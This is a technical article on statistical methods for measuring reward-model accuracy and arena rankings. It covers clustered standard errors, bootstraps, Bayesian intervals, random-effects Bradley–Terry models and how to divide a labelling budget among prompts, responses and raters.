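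Ignoring crossed clusters can understate the uncertainty of other statistics much more than that of an average. *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models* (2023) fitted a regression to data in which customers were crossed with items. Ignoring both kinds of cluster made the estimated variances of the coefficients between 3 and 954 times too small. A developer who estimates how a reward model's errors depend on response length could face a similar problem.

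### Comparisons that each involve two policies

A comparison can involve two policies, so policy clusters overlap and the one-way formula doesn't apply to them. Clustering by pair of policies isn't enough, because if the reward model scores policy A's responses too low, its errors on comparisons of A with B will be correlated with its errors on comparisons of A with C.

Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, solved the same problem for political science, where a change of leader in one country affects its relations with every other country. Their estimator keeps the covariance of any two observations that share at least one member. For held-out accuracy it simplifies to

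dyadic variance = (1/n²) × (sum of S² over policies − sum of S² over pairs of policies).

The first sum counts a pair of comparisons twice if both involve the same two policies, and the second sum subtracts the extra count. In simulations with 20 to 150 units, Aronow and colleagues found the method quite reliable from about 50 to 100 units. Standard errors that accounted only for repeated observations of the same pair of units were far too small.

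Most preference datasets have far fewer than 50 policies. In the table of eight comparisons at the start, which involved only policies A, B and C, the dyadic variance is exactly zero. Any two comparisons among three policies share at least one policy, so the formula adds up the products of deviations for every possible pair of comparisons. That total equals the square of the sum of all deviations, which is zero because deviations from an average always add up to zero.

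The same arithmetic makes the dyadic variance estimate too small when there are few policies. If all pairs of policies occur equally often, two random comparisons share a policy 60% of the time with six policies, 23% with 17 and 3% with 116. When the policies' separate contributions cause all of the error, the estimate is on average too small by the same percentage, so with six policies it averages only 40% of the true variance.

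### Resampling whole clusters

A bootstrap is an alternative to these formulas. For a test set clustered by prompt, the steps are:

1. Draw as many prompts as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some prompts come up twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the comparisons on each drawn prompt, repeating them if the prompt came up more than once.
3. Calculate the accuracy.
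4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of a 95% interval.

For the twelve comparisons, the standard deviation of the redrawn accuracies is again 20.4 points. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful for statistics with no convenient formula, such as a model's rank on a leaderboard.

When prompts and raters are crossed, *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) resamples them separately. Each comparison's weight is the number of times its prompt was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn. If a prompt is drawn twice and a rater three times, that rater's comparison on that prompt counts six times.

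Statisticians have proved that no bootstrap gets the variance exactly right for crossed data. Owen compares the errors of two versions using a simple model in which prompts, raters and leftover noise contribute variances σ²_P, σ²_R and σ²_E to each result. Let ν_P be the average number of comparisons on the same prompt, counting the comparison itself, and ν_R the average number by the same rater. Then, approximately:

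| Method | Variance of the accuracy, times n | Example of 8,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| True value | ν_P σ²_P + ν_R σ²_R + σ²_E | 10.4 |
| Resampling single comparisons | σ²_P + σ²_R + σ²_E | 1.0 |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | (ν_P + 2) σ²_P + (ν_R + 2) σ²_R + 3σ²_E | 12.4 |

The last column uses a total variance of 1 for a single result, with ν_P = 8, ν_R = 400 and variance shares of 0.2 for prompts, 0.02 for raters and 0.78 for the residual. The pigeonhole interval is about 9% too wide, while resampling single comparisons gives an interval less than a third of the correct width. The pigeonhole method overestimates the variance most when prompts and raters have little effect on the results, because it then triples the variance. Subtracting twice the single-comparison resampling variance from the pigeonhole variance removes the excess, though the result can be negative.

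*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends this approach to three or more crossed factors. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid in large samples, including for nonlinear estimates.

### Twenty raters or six policies

Cluster-robust methods rely on having many clusters. With few, the standard error is too small on average because it is based on deviations from the sample accuracy, which those clusters have pulled towards their own results. The standard error is also imprecise, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too low. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval would contain the true accuracy if clusters were equal in size and all the error came from normally distributed cluster effects.

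| Clusters | Actual coverage with a multiplier of 1.96 | Multiplier from the t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 raters | 93% | 2.09 |
| 6 policies, compared in pairs | 73% | 2.57 |
| 4 prompts | 81% | 3.18 |

The simplest correction for G separate clusters is to multiply the variance by G/(G − 1) and take the interval's multiplier from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. With 20 raters who each label the same number of comparisons, this makes the interval about 10% longer. With six policies, the variance must be divided by 0.4 instead of multiplied by G/(G − 1), and together with the larger t multiplier this makes the interval about twice as long.

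Real raters don't all make the same number of comparisons. According to *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022), the t distribution can be unreliable when clusters are few or differ greatly. In the earlier example, where 20 of the 100 raters made 80% of the comparisons, the raters provide about as much information on differences between raters as 31 equally busy ones would, so using 99 degrees of freedom would be too optimistic.

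One alternative the paper discusses is the wild cluster bootstrap. To test whether the true accuracy could be 60%, the analyst subtracts 0.6 from every result, then repeatedly multiplies the deviations by random signs, using the same sign for all deviations in a cluster. Each time, the analyst divides the average deviation by its clustered standard error. If the ratio in the real data is more extreme than 95% of these simulated ratios, the analyst rejects 60%. The confidence interval consists of all the accuracies that this test does not reject.

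The method worked well in early simulations with as few as five clusters, but with four clusters a 95% interval can't exclude any accuracy. Four clusters allow only 16 choices of signs, and reversing every sign gives an equally extreme ratio, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 12.5%. With six clusters, the minimum is 3.1%. The method also needs separate clusters, so it doesn't directly apply to policies compared in pairs.

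*Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) presents a permutation test for regressions with crossed clusters. The test doesn't require many clusters, but it assumes that relabelling the prompts or the raters would leave the distribution of the regression errors unchanged. It is better suited to testing, for example, whether accuracy depends on response length than to computing an interval for the accuracy itself.

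### Bayesian intervals for small test sets

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated data with known true accuracies. They drew 100 true accuracies at random and, for each one, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual normal intervals in large samples, but even with 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

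For clustered questions, each cluster had its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution (a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) around the overall accuracy. Of the methods tested on these small samples, only a Bayesian model with the same cluster structure had the right coverage. The ordinary interval and Miller's clustered version did not.

Bowyer and colleagues compute the Bayesian interval by drawing 10,000 random pairs of an overall accuracy, θ, and a number, d, that is small when clusters differ greatly. They weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed numbers of right answers across all clusters, then take percentiles of the weighted θ values. The last row below shows these percentiles for the twelve comparisons.

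| Method | 95% interval for the twelve comparisons |
|---|---|
| Binomial | 40% to 93% |
| Clustered by prompt, multiplier 1.96 | 27% to 107% |
| Clustered, with the G/(G − 1) correction and t multiplier | −8% to 142% |
| Bayesian, clustered by prompt | About 26% to 90% |

The t interval is appropriately wide for a sample of four prompts, but about a third of it lies below 0% or above 100%. The Bayesian interval stays between 0% and 100% because the model allows only accuracies in that range. Its width depends partly on the analyst's assumptions about d, since four prompts provide little information about how much prompts differ.

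The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues are a hard test of clustered standard errors. The intra-cluster correlation in this model is 1/(1 + d), and their distribution for d gives an average of about 0.6, which is much higher than seems likely for comparisons on a shared prompt. The Bayesian method also had the advantage of assuming the same distributions that generated the data, though it still did well when they drew the true accuracies from other distributions. They agree that normal intervals are fine for benchmarks with thousands of independent examples. But 8,000 comparisons from 20 raters are still a small sample of raters, so the number of comparisons alone doesn't justify using the simpler formula.

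Their model has only one kind of cluster. For crossed clusters, a Bayesian hierarchical model can add a term for each:

log-odds of being right = average + prompt effect + rater effect + effects of the two policies.

The model estimates how much each kind of effect varies, and the interval reflects the uncertainty in those estimates. The analyst has to average the predicted accuracy over new prompts, raters and policies, rather than convert the average log-odds into a percentage. If the average log-odds is 1.5 and the effects have a combined standard deviation of 1.5, accuracy is 82% in a typical case but about 75% overall.

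Non-Bayesian versions of such models can fail without warning. When Mandujano Reyes fitted one to weakly clustered right-or-wrong results, the software estimated the variance between clusters as exactly zero, so the model gave the same answer as one that ignored clustering.

### Comparing two reward models on one test set

Developers often want to know which of two reward models is better, rather than how accurate each is. If both models judge the same comparisons, the analyst should subtract one model's result from the other's on each comparison, then apply the clustered formula to these differences. Each difference is 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

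Suppose a second reward model judges the same twelve comparisons and gets the same results as the first, except for one extra error on prompt 2 and another on prompt 3. Its accuracy is 50%, so the first model leads by 16.7 points. The standard error of that lead depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, binomial | 19.8 points |
| Unpaired, clustered by prompt | 27.6 points |
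| Paired, ignoring clusters | 10.8 points |
| Paired, clustered by prompt | 8.3 points |

Pairing helps because both models get everything right on prompt 1 and everything wrong on prompt 4, so those prompts provide no evidence about which model is better. Clustering then reduces the standard error further, since no prompt has more than one disagreement. But four prompts are too few to draw a conclusion. With the corrections for few clusters, the 95% interval is the 16.7-point lead plus or minus about 31 points.

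Even with pairing, a developer needs a large test set to compare two reward models. If the models differ in correctness on 20% of comparisons, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 3,900 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point gap in accuracy. A design effect of 1.5 for the paired differences would raise this to about 5,900.

With more than two models, some differences will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant in separate paired tests, but only three remained significant after correction for the number of tests. He also found that a mixed model with a term for subject category but none for individual questions did not keep the precision gained by pairing. Adding the question term reduced the standard error of a difference from 1.57 to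 1.30 points, close to the paired test's 1.28. A reward model developer should likewise include a term for each comparison as well as each prompt.

### Rankings fitted to arena votes

Arenas use the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into a score for each chatbot. The same correction applies to these scores, even though they aren't averages. Each vote has a residual, the vote minus its predicted probability, which pushes one chatbot's score up and the other's down. A cluster-robust calculation adds up each voter's pushes and then squares the total, so a voter who always prefers long answers counts as one source of error, however many votes they cast.

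Analyses of three recent arenas resample single votes or matches instead. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. They kept one vote per conversation and drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of single votes. They acknowledge that this treats votes as independent and can't account for people who vote repeatedly. They also resampled whole weeks to test whether the results are stable over time, but they don't regard this as a substitute for clustering by user.

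*RSI Arena* (2026) likewise resamples single votes, and it computes its first set of ratings from only 795 votes and its second from 1,096. *SWE-Duel* (2026), which ranks coding agents, resamples matches. Its intervals are so wide that no two adjacent agents in the ranking can be distinguished at the 95% level, and the top agent's true rank could be from first to fifth. Positive correlations between matches would make those ranks even less certain.

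Ignoring clustering by voter may make little difference in an arena whose users each vote only a few times. With 2.5 votes per address, as in the 2023 Arena release, and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, accounting for clustering would widen intervals by only about 7% if everyone voted equally often. A few very active voters could make the effect much larger, and usually only the arena's operators can check whether there are such voters.

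Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, cluster by voter in their design for an arena of computer-using agents. They also assign a random sample of tasks to three judges instead of one, which would help show how much judges differ. But all their numbers are illustrative, so the paper doesn't show how much clustering widens the intervals in practice.

Ranks need wider intervals than scores because a chatbot's rank depends on comparisons with many other models at once. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) recalculated intervals from 140,000 Arena votes so that each model's interval would contain its true rank with the stated probability. About half of the models kept the rank range that Arena reports, and the others got a wider one. This correction accounts for the number of models but not for people who vote repeatedly, so an arena may need a second correction for them.

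### What reward model benchmarks report

The main results table for RewardBench 2 gives each reward model's scores without error bars. For most prompts, though, Malik and colleagues count the model as right only if it picks the best of four responses. This avoids one kind of clustering, because each prompt contributes one result instead of three comparisons that share a response.

Sampling error is still large, because the final score is an unweighted average of six categories, and some are small. The top model in the table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 66.3% on the 160 prompts that test precise instruction following. The binomial formula gives that score a 95% interval of about ±7 points. Combining the six categories in the same way gives the model's average of 84.1 an interval of about ±2 points. (This is approximate, because the score for one category, Ties, isn't a simple accuracy.)

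The two smallest categories, precise instruction following and Ties, contain 14% of the prompts but account for about two-thirds of the variance in that average. Adding prompts to them would therefore improve precision much more than adding the same number elsewhere.

The second model in the table averages 82.1, two points behind. A paired test could show whether that gap is larger than chance would explain, but it needs each model's result on every prompt, not just the averages. Even very large benchmarks can fail to distinguish models with similar scores. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine language models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models weren't significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. He had only average scores, so he couldn't run a paired test, which might have found more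 of these gaps significant.

### Software

Most of these methods need only a table with one row per comparison and columns for its prompt, rater, policies and result.

| Method | Software |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap of whole clusters | evalci (Python) |
| Bayesian intervals for small or clustered test sets | bayes_evals (Python) |
| One-way and two-way clustered standard errors | Stata, SAS |
| Checks for unusually influential clusters | summclust (Stata) |
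| Mixed models with several kinds of cluster | lme4 (R) |

Chandrahas released evalci in 2026. It reads results from two common evaluation programs, and its function cluster_ci resamples whole clusters. Its functions for comparing two models work on single items, so they don't account for clustering. To get an interval that is both paired and clustered, an analyst can calculate the difference between the two models on each comparison and resample those differences by prompt.

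## Which of prompts, raters and policies should count as random samples?

Prompts should almost always count as a random sample, because developers want a reward model to work on prompts that aren't in the test set. Raters should count as a random sample when a claim covers people other than those who did the labelling. Policies rarely should, because the policy a developer trains against the reward model isn't a random draw from any population.

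Statisticians call a factor such as prompts or raters random if the prompts or raters in the data stand in for others that could have been used, and fixed if the conclusion concerns only those in the data. The choice depends on the target population and determines which sources of variation a confidence interval has to account for. Researchers in other fields have argued about this choice since the 1960s.

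### Words, faces and ponds

Suppose a psychologist times 50 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and finds that they read the nouns faster. The usual test averages each person's times for the nouns and for the verbs, then checks whether the difference is consistent from person to person. The result could be highly significant even if the whole effect came from two awkward verbs, because everybody read the same two verbs. Herbert Clark argued in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) that such a result holds only for those 40 words unless the analysis also treats the words as a sample of the language. Clark made the problem famous, but Coleman had raised it in 1964, according to the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

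Clark's remedy combines two tests. F₁ compares the effect with its variation over people, and F₂ compares it with its variation over words. The combined statistic is

min F′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂).

If F₁ is 9 and F₂ is 5, each is significant by itself, since the threshold is about 4. But min F′ is only 3.2, so the psychologist can't claim that the difference holds for new people and new words together.

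With two conditions, F is the squared difference between them divided by its estimated variance, so min F′ divides the squared difference by the sum of the variances from F₁ and F₂. This is close to the two-way standard error for crossed clusters, except that Clark's formula doesn't subtract the overlap, so it counts the leftover noise twice. This partly explains why Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found min F′ very conservative when words differ little or when people respond similarly to the conditions. They also found that F₁ or F₂ alone could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases.

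Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, made the same case about experiments that show participants photographs of people. Researchers choose a few faces to represent a whole group, then usually analyse the data as if those faces were the whole group. Judd and colleagues recommend a mixed model with crossed random effects for participants and stimuli, and they apply it to several well-known datasets, including Bem's 2011 experiments on precognition. In simulations under realistic conditions, treating the stimuli as fixed could raise the false-positive rate above 50%. According to Wolsiefer, results from such an analysis generalise to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same stimuli.

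Preference data can produce error rates that high. In the earlier test set of 8,000 comparisons, shared prompts and raters multiplied the variance of the accuracy by 10.4. A test at the 5% level that ignored both would reject the true accuracy about 54% of the time. Clustering by prompt alone would reduce this to 35%, and by rater alone to 7%.

In 1984, Stuart Hurlbert criticised a related error in ecology, which he called pseudoreplication. An ecologist who fertilises one pond, leaves another alone and takes 50 water samples from each has 100 measurements but only one pond per treatment. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite Hurlbert on pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate replicates. In their test of language models' cultural values, they treat each scenario as the unit of analysis, however many responses it produced.

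Better statistical analysis can't fix the pond experiment, because one pond per treatment provides no information about how much ponds differ. Likewise, a preference dataset from a single AI rater or labelling company provides no information about how much raters or companies differ.

Some psychologists thought Clark's remedy went too far. Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, argued that researchers who control differences between items by matching or counterbalancing them don't need separate analyses by subject and by item. If every word appears equally often in both conditions, a difficult word slows responses in both and doesn't affect the difference between them. Testing two reward models on the same comparisons is a form of matching, but some prompts may still favour one model over the other, so a different sample of prompts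 could change the measured difference between the models.

### When correlation is no reason to cluster

Economists often have the opposite problem, because many of them cluster whenever doing so makes a difference. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that correlation within clusters isn't a reason to cluster. In their framework, only two things can justify it:

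- **Clustered sampling.** The population of interest contains clusters that the sample missed.
- **Clustered assignment.** Units in the same cluster tend to get the same treatment.

An analyst can tell from the data whether treatment was assigned by cluster, but has to know how the sample was drawn to tell whether the population contains clusters that were not sampled.

In the 2017 version of their paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues simulated a population of ten million people in 100 equal clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the rest, so its average effect was zero. They drew 1% of the people at random, assigned the treatment at random and estimated the effect, repeating this 10,000 times. The ordinary standard error averaged 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error averaged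 0.051, and its intervals always contained the true effect because they were about seven times too wide.

The ordinary standard error is correct if the population of interest is those 100 clusters. The clustered one would have been correct if the 100 had been drawn at random from 1,000, and the data would have looked the same.

Real data often lie between these cases. Abadie and colleagues used census data on 2.6 million Americans to estimate how much more people with some college education earn. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by state. The sample includes every state, but college attendance varies from state to state. Their own method accounts for both facts and gives 0.0035.

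When a sample includes a share q of all the clusters in the population, they show that

true variance = q × (variance if every cluster were sampled) + (1 − q) × (usual clustered variance).

The same logic applies to averages such as held-out accuracy. Suppose the 20 raters in the test set of 8,000 comparisons are a random half of a company's 40 raters, and the developer wants to know how well the reward model predicts the preferences of all 40. The design effect would be 10.4 if the raters were a sample from an unlimited population and 2.4 if the 20 were the whole population. With q = 0.5 it is 6.4, and the 95% interval is ±2.5 points, compared with ±3.2 for an unlimited population.

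When a developer runs an experiment on the labelling itself, whether to cluster by rater depends partly on how the treatment is assigned. If half of the raters get new instructions and half keep the old ones, the developer has to cluster by rater, even if the comparisons are a random sample. If the instructions are instead chosen at random for each comparison and the developer cares only about the current raters, clustering by rater would make the confidence interval too wide.

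The economists' argument conflicts with Clark's less than it seems to. Clark was concerned with words missing from the experiment, a case of clustered sampling from a very large population. The dispute is over cases where every group is present. For example, language models' results on MMLU-Pro are slightly correlated within its 14 subject categories. Under the traditional view, that correlation is enough reason to cluster by subject. The economists' argument implies that a developer who cares about exactly those 14 subjects shouldn't cluster by them, because another test would use the same ones.

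Their view is more convincing for preference data, because almost any way of grouping comparisons, whether by topic, language or day of the week, shows some correlation within groups. But it assumes that the data are a random sample from a known population, and hardly any preference dataset was collected that way. InstructGPT's prompts came from whichever customers were using OpenAI's models at the time. Treating such prompts as random means imagining the other prompts that the same process might have produced, which is what people usually mean by "prompts like these".

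Random effects also cover only the factors that vary in the data. In *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, Yarkoni summarises his argument that the random-effects models psychologists use limit their conclusions far more than most of them realise. A model with random raters describes other raters who would have worked for the same company under the same instructions, not people in general.

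### Three claims about a two-point lead

Suppose two reward models judge the earlier test set of 8,000 comparisons, which covers 1,000 prompts and 20 raters. One model is right two percentage points more often than the other, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the comparisons. For illustration, assume that variation between prompts accounts for 5% of the variance in the models' differences in correctness, and variation between raters for 1%.

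| Claim | Random factors | Lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better on this benchmark | None | Exactly 2 points |
| Better on prompts like these, for these raters | Prompts | 2 ± 1.1 points |
| Better on prompts like these, for raters in general | Prompts and raters | 2 ± 2.3 points |

The claim "better on this benchmark" needs no confidence interval, because the benchmark's comparisons and labels are the whole population the claim describes. Clark would object only if a reader took the claim to be about other prompts.

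The claim "better on prompts like these" requires treating the prompts as a random sample under either view. The 1,000 prompts are a tiny share of those users might write, so the sampling is clustered and q is close to zero. The lead is still clear when prompts are treated as random. An analyst should also cluster by topic only if they believe the benchmark left out topics that matter.

The claim "better for raters in general" isn't established, even though only 1% of the variance lies between raters. If the 20 raters are a panel of doctors whose judgment the developer wants to reproduce, the developer doesn't need that claim, and the narrower interval is the right one. If they are contractors standing in for millions of users, the developer needs at least the wider interval, because the contractors weren't randomly sampled from those users.

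A developer may want to claim that one reward model is better than another at judging the policy it will be used to train. Adding random effects for policies can't support this claim, for the reason given at the start of the section. It is better to treat policies as fixed and report the reward model's lead separately for each one. Treating policies as random makes sense for a claim about language models in general, but only if the sample includes enough policies. Didenko and colleagues note that with 11 to 20 models as clusters, a test at the 5% level gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

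### What cancels when a rater compares two responses

To treat raters as random, an analyst has to decide how they vary. Anything that raises or lowers both responses' scores equally cancels out of a comparison, so the variation can't be in raters' generosity. The effect of a prompt that makes every answer equally poor also cancels out.

Cattelan points out that an explanatory variable such as a judge's age can't enter a model of paired comparisons by itself, because it is the same for both objects. It can enter only through an interaction, such as older judges preferring one kind of object.

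Cattelan's main example is a survey of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six European universities in pairs as places to spend a semester. Knowing a foreign language affected their choices involving the university where it is spoken. Leaving ties aside, the estimates imply that a good knowledge of French raised the chance of choosing Paris over an equally attractive rival from 50% to about 74%, and that a good knowledge of Italian raised the chance for Milan to 84%. Knowing English made little difference to how often students chose London, which was already the most popular choice.

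Language models produce too many distinct responses for each to have its own rater effect, so rater effects have to act through features of the text. Liu, Shi and Sun write a reward model's score as a weighted sum of features taken from the network's internal representation of the prompt and response. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In this model, a rater's taste is a change in the weights, such as a higher weight on length.

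This cancellation applies to models of which response the rater chose, but not to models of whether the reward model was right. A prompt can make all of its comparisons difficult, so a model of accuracy needs a prompt effect.

### A Bradley–Terry model with random effects

A model that lets the value of length vary can test how well a reward model's scores explain the choices of many raters. For rater j and prompt i,

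log-odds of choosing response 1 = (r₁ − r₂) + (w₁ − w₂) + (γ + pᵢ + tⱼ) × (length₁ − length₂).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores, and γ is the average value of length that those scores miss. The terms w, p and t are random effects with an average of zero, and the analysis estimates a variance for each:

- **Response variance (w).** Raters in general may like a response more or less than its score and length imply. Every comparison that includes the response shares this error.
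- **Prompt variance (p).** Extra length may suit a request for an essay but not a yes-or-no question.
- **Rater variance (t).** Some people like long answers more than others do, whatever the prompt.

Suppose γ is 0.2 per hundred words, and its standard deviation across raters is 0.5. On an average prompt, about 66% of raters then lean towards the longer of two otherwise equal responses. A reward model that added 0.2 per hundred words would match the average taste but would score the longer response higher even for the other 34%, who lean towards the shorter one.

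Estimating these variances requires comparisons between responses of different lengths, because responses of equal length provide no information about anyone's preference for length. If each prompt has only one comparison, the model can hardly distinguish a prompt that suits long answers from an error in scoring one response.

In an arena with a modest number of policies, the analyst can instead give every rater a separate deviation for each policy. Cattelan describes models of this kind, in which the worth of an object to a judge is its average worth plus a random effect for that judge and object. Adding a similar effect for prompts gives

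log-odds that A beats B = (θ_A − θ_B) + (c_iA − c_iB) + (d_jA − d_jB),

where θ is a policy's average strength, c is its extra strength on prompt i, and d is its extra appeal to rater j.

Comparisons don't fully determine the variances of these deviations. Suppose raters' opinions of three policies vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The difference between any two opinions then has a variance of 2. Cattelan gives another set of variances, 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, that also gives every difference a variance of 2 if the opinions are suitably correlated. Raters are then twice as divided about the second policy as about the first, but the predicted choices are exactly the same. An analyst therefore can't say which policy raters disagree about most without a further assumption.

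Fitting the model is also hard, because the random effects make a rater's choices dependent and their joint probability has no simple formula. Cattelan proposes pairwise likelihood, which multiplies the joint probabilities of each pair of choices made by the same rater and ignores larger combinations. In one simulation with 100 raters and four objects, the average estimate of each parameter was within 16.1% of the true value. A common alternative, which estimates correlations between the choices and then fits the model to those, was off by as much as 44.1%. Computing the full likelihood worked best, but the software sometimes failed to find a solution.

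### The typical rater and the average over raters

Generalised estimating equations (GEE), which Liang and Zeger introduced in 1986, avoid random effects altogether. The analyst models the average probability of a choice over all raters and guesses how choices within a cluster are correlated. The estimates solve

sum over clusters of (sensitivity of predictions to the parameters) × (assumed covariance)⁻¹ × (labels − predicted probabilities) = 0.

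Cluster-robust standard errors protect against a wrong assumption about the correlation among comparisons. If the analyst assumes no correlation, the estimated scores are the same as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and only their standard errors change.

Random-effects models and generalized estimating equations (GEE) estimate different quantities. Suppose a typical rater's log-odds of preferring policy A are 1, a 73% chance, and the log-odds vary across raters with a standard deviation of 1.5. Averaged over all raters, the chance is only 67%, or log-odds of 0.71. A random-effects model estimates the typical rater's log-odds of 1, and GEE estimates the population's 0.71. GEE is the more direct choice for predicting how often users will prefer A, but a developer who wants to adapt a chatbot to individuals needs the random effects.

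Generalized estimating equations (GEE) make weaker assumptions than a random-effects model, but they need many clusters, and their standard form handles only one kind of cluster, such as prompts or raters but not both. A random-effects model can handle crossed prompts and raters, but it assumes a distribution for each effect.

Mandujano Reyes makes a similar comparison for language model benchmarks. A mixed model with one random effect per cluster assumes that any two questions in the same cluster are equally correlated, whichever cluster they come from. If so, its standard error agrees with the clustered one. If some clusters contain near-duplicates and others don't, the mixed model uses a single compromise correlation for all of them, whereas the clustered formula works directly from the data. He suggests computing both standard errors, since a large gap is a sign that clusters differ in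 this way.

### How many random effects to include

Psycholinguists who accept that words are a sample still disagree about how complex the model should be. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011), in a draft of a paper published in 2013, recommend the "maximal" model, which lets every effect vary across subjects and items wherever the design allows. They found that the common practice of giving each subject and item only its own average can produce "catastrophically inflated" false-positive rates.

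That warning applies especially to comparisons. In a Bradley–Terry model, a term for each rater's average captures only a tendency to choose the response that appears first, because the rest of the rater's general level cancels between the two responses. A model with only this term allows raters to differ in position bias but assumes that they all have the same tastes.

However, the maximal model quickly becomes too large. With ten features, it has 10 variances and 45 correlations for raters, and another 55 parameters for prompts. So many parameters can't be estimated reliably from twenty raters. In *Balancing Type I error and power in linear mixed models* (2017), Matuschek and colleagues used simulations to show that a maximal model can make real effects considerably harder to detect. They recommend using a model selection criterion to keep only the random effects that the data support.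 In data typical of psycholinguistics, this gave more power without more false positives.

A reasonable compromise is to simplify only the terms for features outside the main claim, where simplifying does much less harm. A developer who wants to show that a reward model undervalues short answers should let the effect of length vary across both raters and prompts, even if the selection criterion would drop one of those terms. With few raters, the criterion may drop a variance because there are too few data to detect it.

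### Splitting the variance with generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological tests, divides the variance of a score among the parts of the measurement. If several raters score responses from several policies to the same prompts, then

variance of one score = policy + rater + prompt + (policy × rater) + (policy × prompt) + (rater × prompt) + residual.

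The rater component reflects how generous each rater is, and the prompt component reflects how good responses to each prompt are in general. The rater × prompt component arises when a rater is unusually harsh on one prompt, whichever policy wrote the response. These three components matter if a developer needs to know whether a policy's average score is above 7 out of 10. They cancel out if the developer only wants to rank the policies, because they shift every policy's score equally.

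For a ranking, the generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in policies' average scores that reflects real differences between policies:

coefficient = V_policy / (V_policy + V_policy×rater / R + V_policy×prompt / P + V_residual / (R × P)),

where R is the number of raters and P the number of prompts. Suppose the four variances are 1, 0.5, 2 and 10, and five raters judge every policy on the same 200 prompts. The coefficient is 1 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.89.

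That figure treats both raters and prompts as random. If the developer cares only about those five raters, a policy's special appeal to them is part of what the developer wants to measure. The 0.1 then belongs in the numerator as well, and the coefficient for the same scores rises to 1.1 / 1.12, or 0.98, because they are no longer meant to describe a wider population of raters.

Repeated judgments add little because asking every rater to judge every response again reduces only the residual, which the formula already divides by the number of raters times the number of prompts. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which taking 20 samples instead of one raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

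## How should a labelling budget be divided among prompts, responses and raters?

To measure held-out accuracy precisely, a developer should usually buy only a few comparisons per prompt and spend the rest of the budget on more prompts and raters. Extra responses per prompt may still make accuracy a slightly better guide to how well a policy will perform after training.

### Comparisons per prompt

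Each new prompt adds to the cost because someone has to write or find it, policies have to respond to it, and a rater has to read it. Another comparison on the same prompt is cheaper but adds less information.

Suppose a new prompt costs c₁, a comparison costs c₂, and the intra-cluster correlation within prompts is ρ. Then k prompts with m comparisons each cost k(c₁ + mc₂), and the variance of the accuracy is σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (km). Multiplying the two cancels k, and the product is smallest when

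m = √[(c₁ / c₂) × (1 − ρ) / ρ].

If a prompt costs five times as much as a comparison and ρ is 0.2, m is √20, or about 4.5. The table shows what a budget equal to the price of 9,000 comparisons would buy at those prices.

| Comparisons per prompt | Prompts | Comparisons | Effective comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,290 | 2,570 | 2,140 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
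| 5 | 900 | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| 8 | 690 | 5,540 | 2,310 |
| 36 | 220 | 7,900 | 990 |

Three to eight comparisons per prompt give more than 90% of the best possible effective sample size, so a developer doesn't need to know the costs exactly. But a large change in the costs or in ρ does matter. If prompts are almost free, as when they come from user logs, one comparison per prompt is best. If ρ is only 0.03, the best number rises to about 13. To handle the same uncertainty in a 2002 survey in Laos, a chapter of the United Nations' *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries* calculates the best cluster size under several assumed correlations.

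A developer could also pay a second rater to judge the same pair. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicts how a panel of raters will label an item, tested 15 budgets and found that spreading labels over more items did better than concentrating them at every budget, significantly so at 14.

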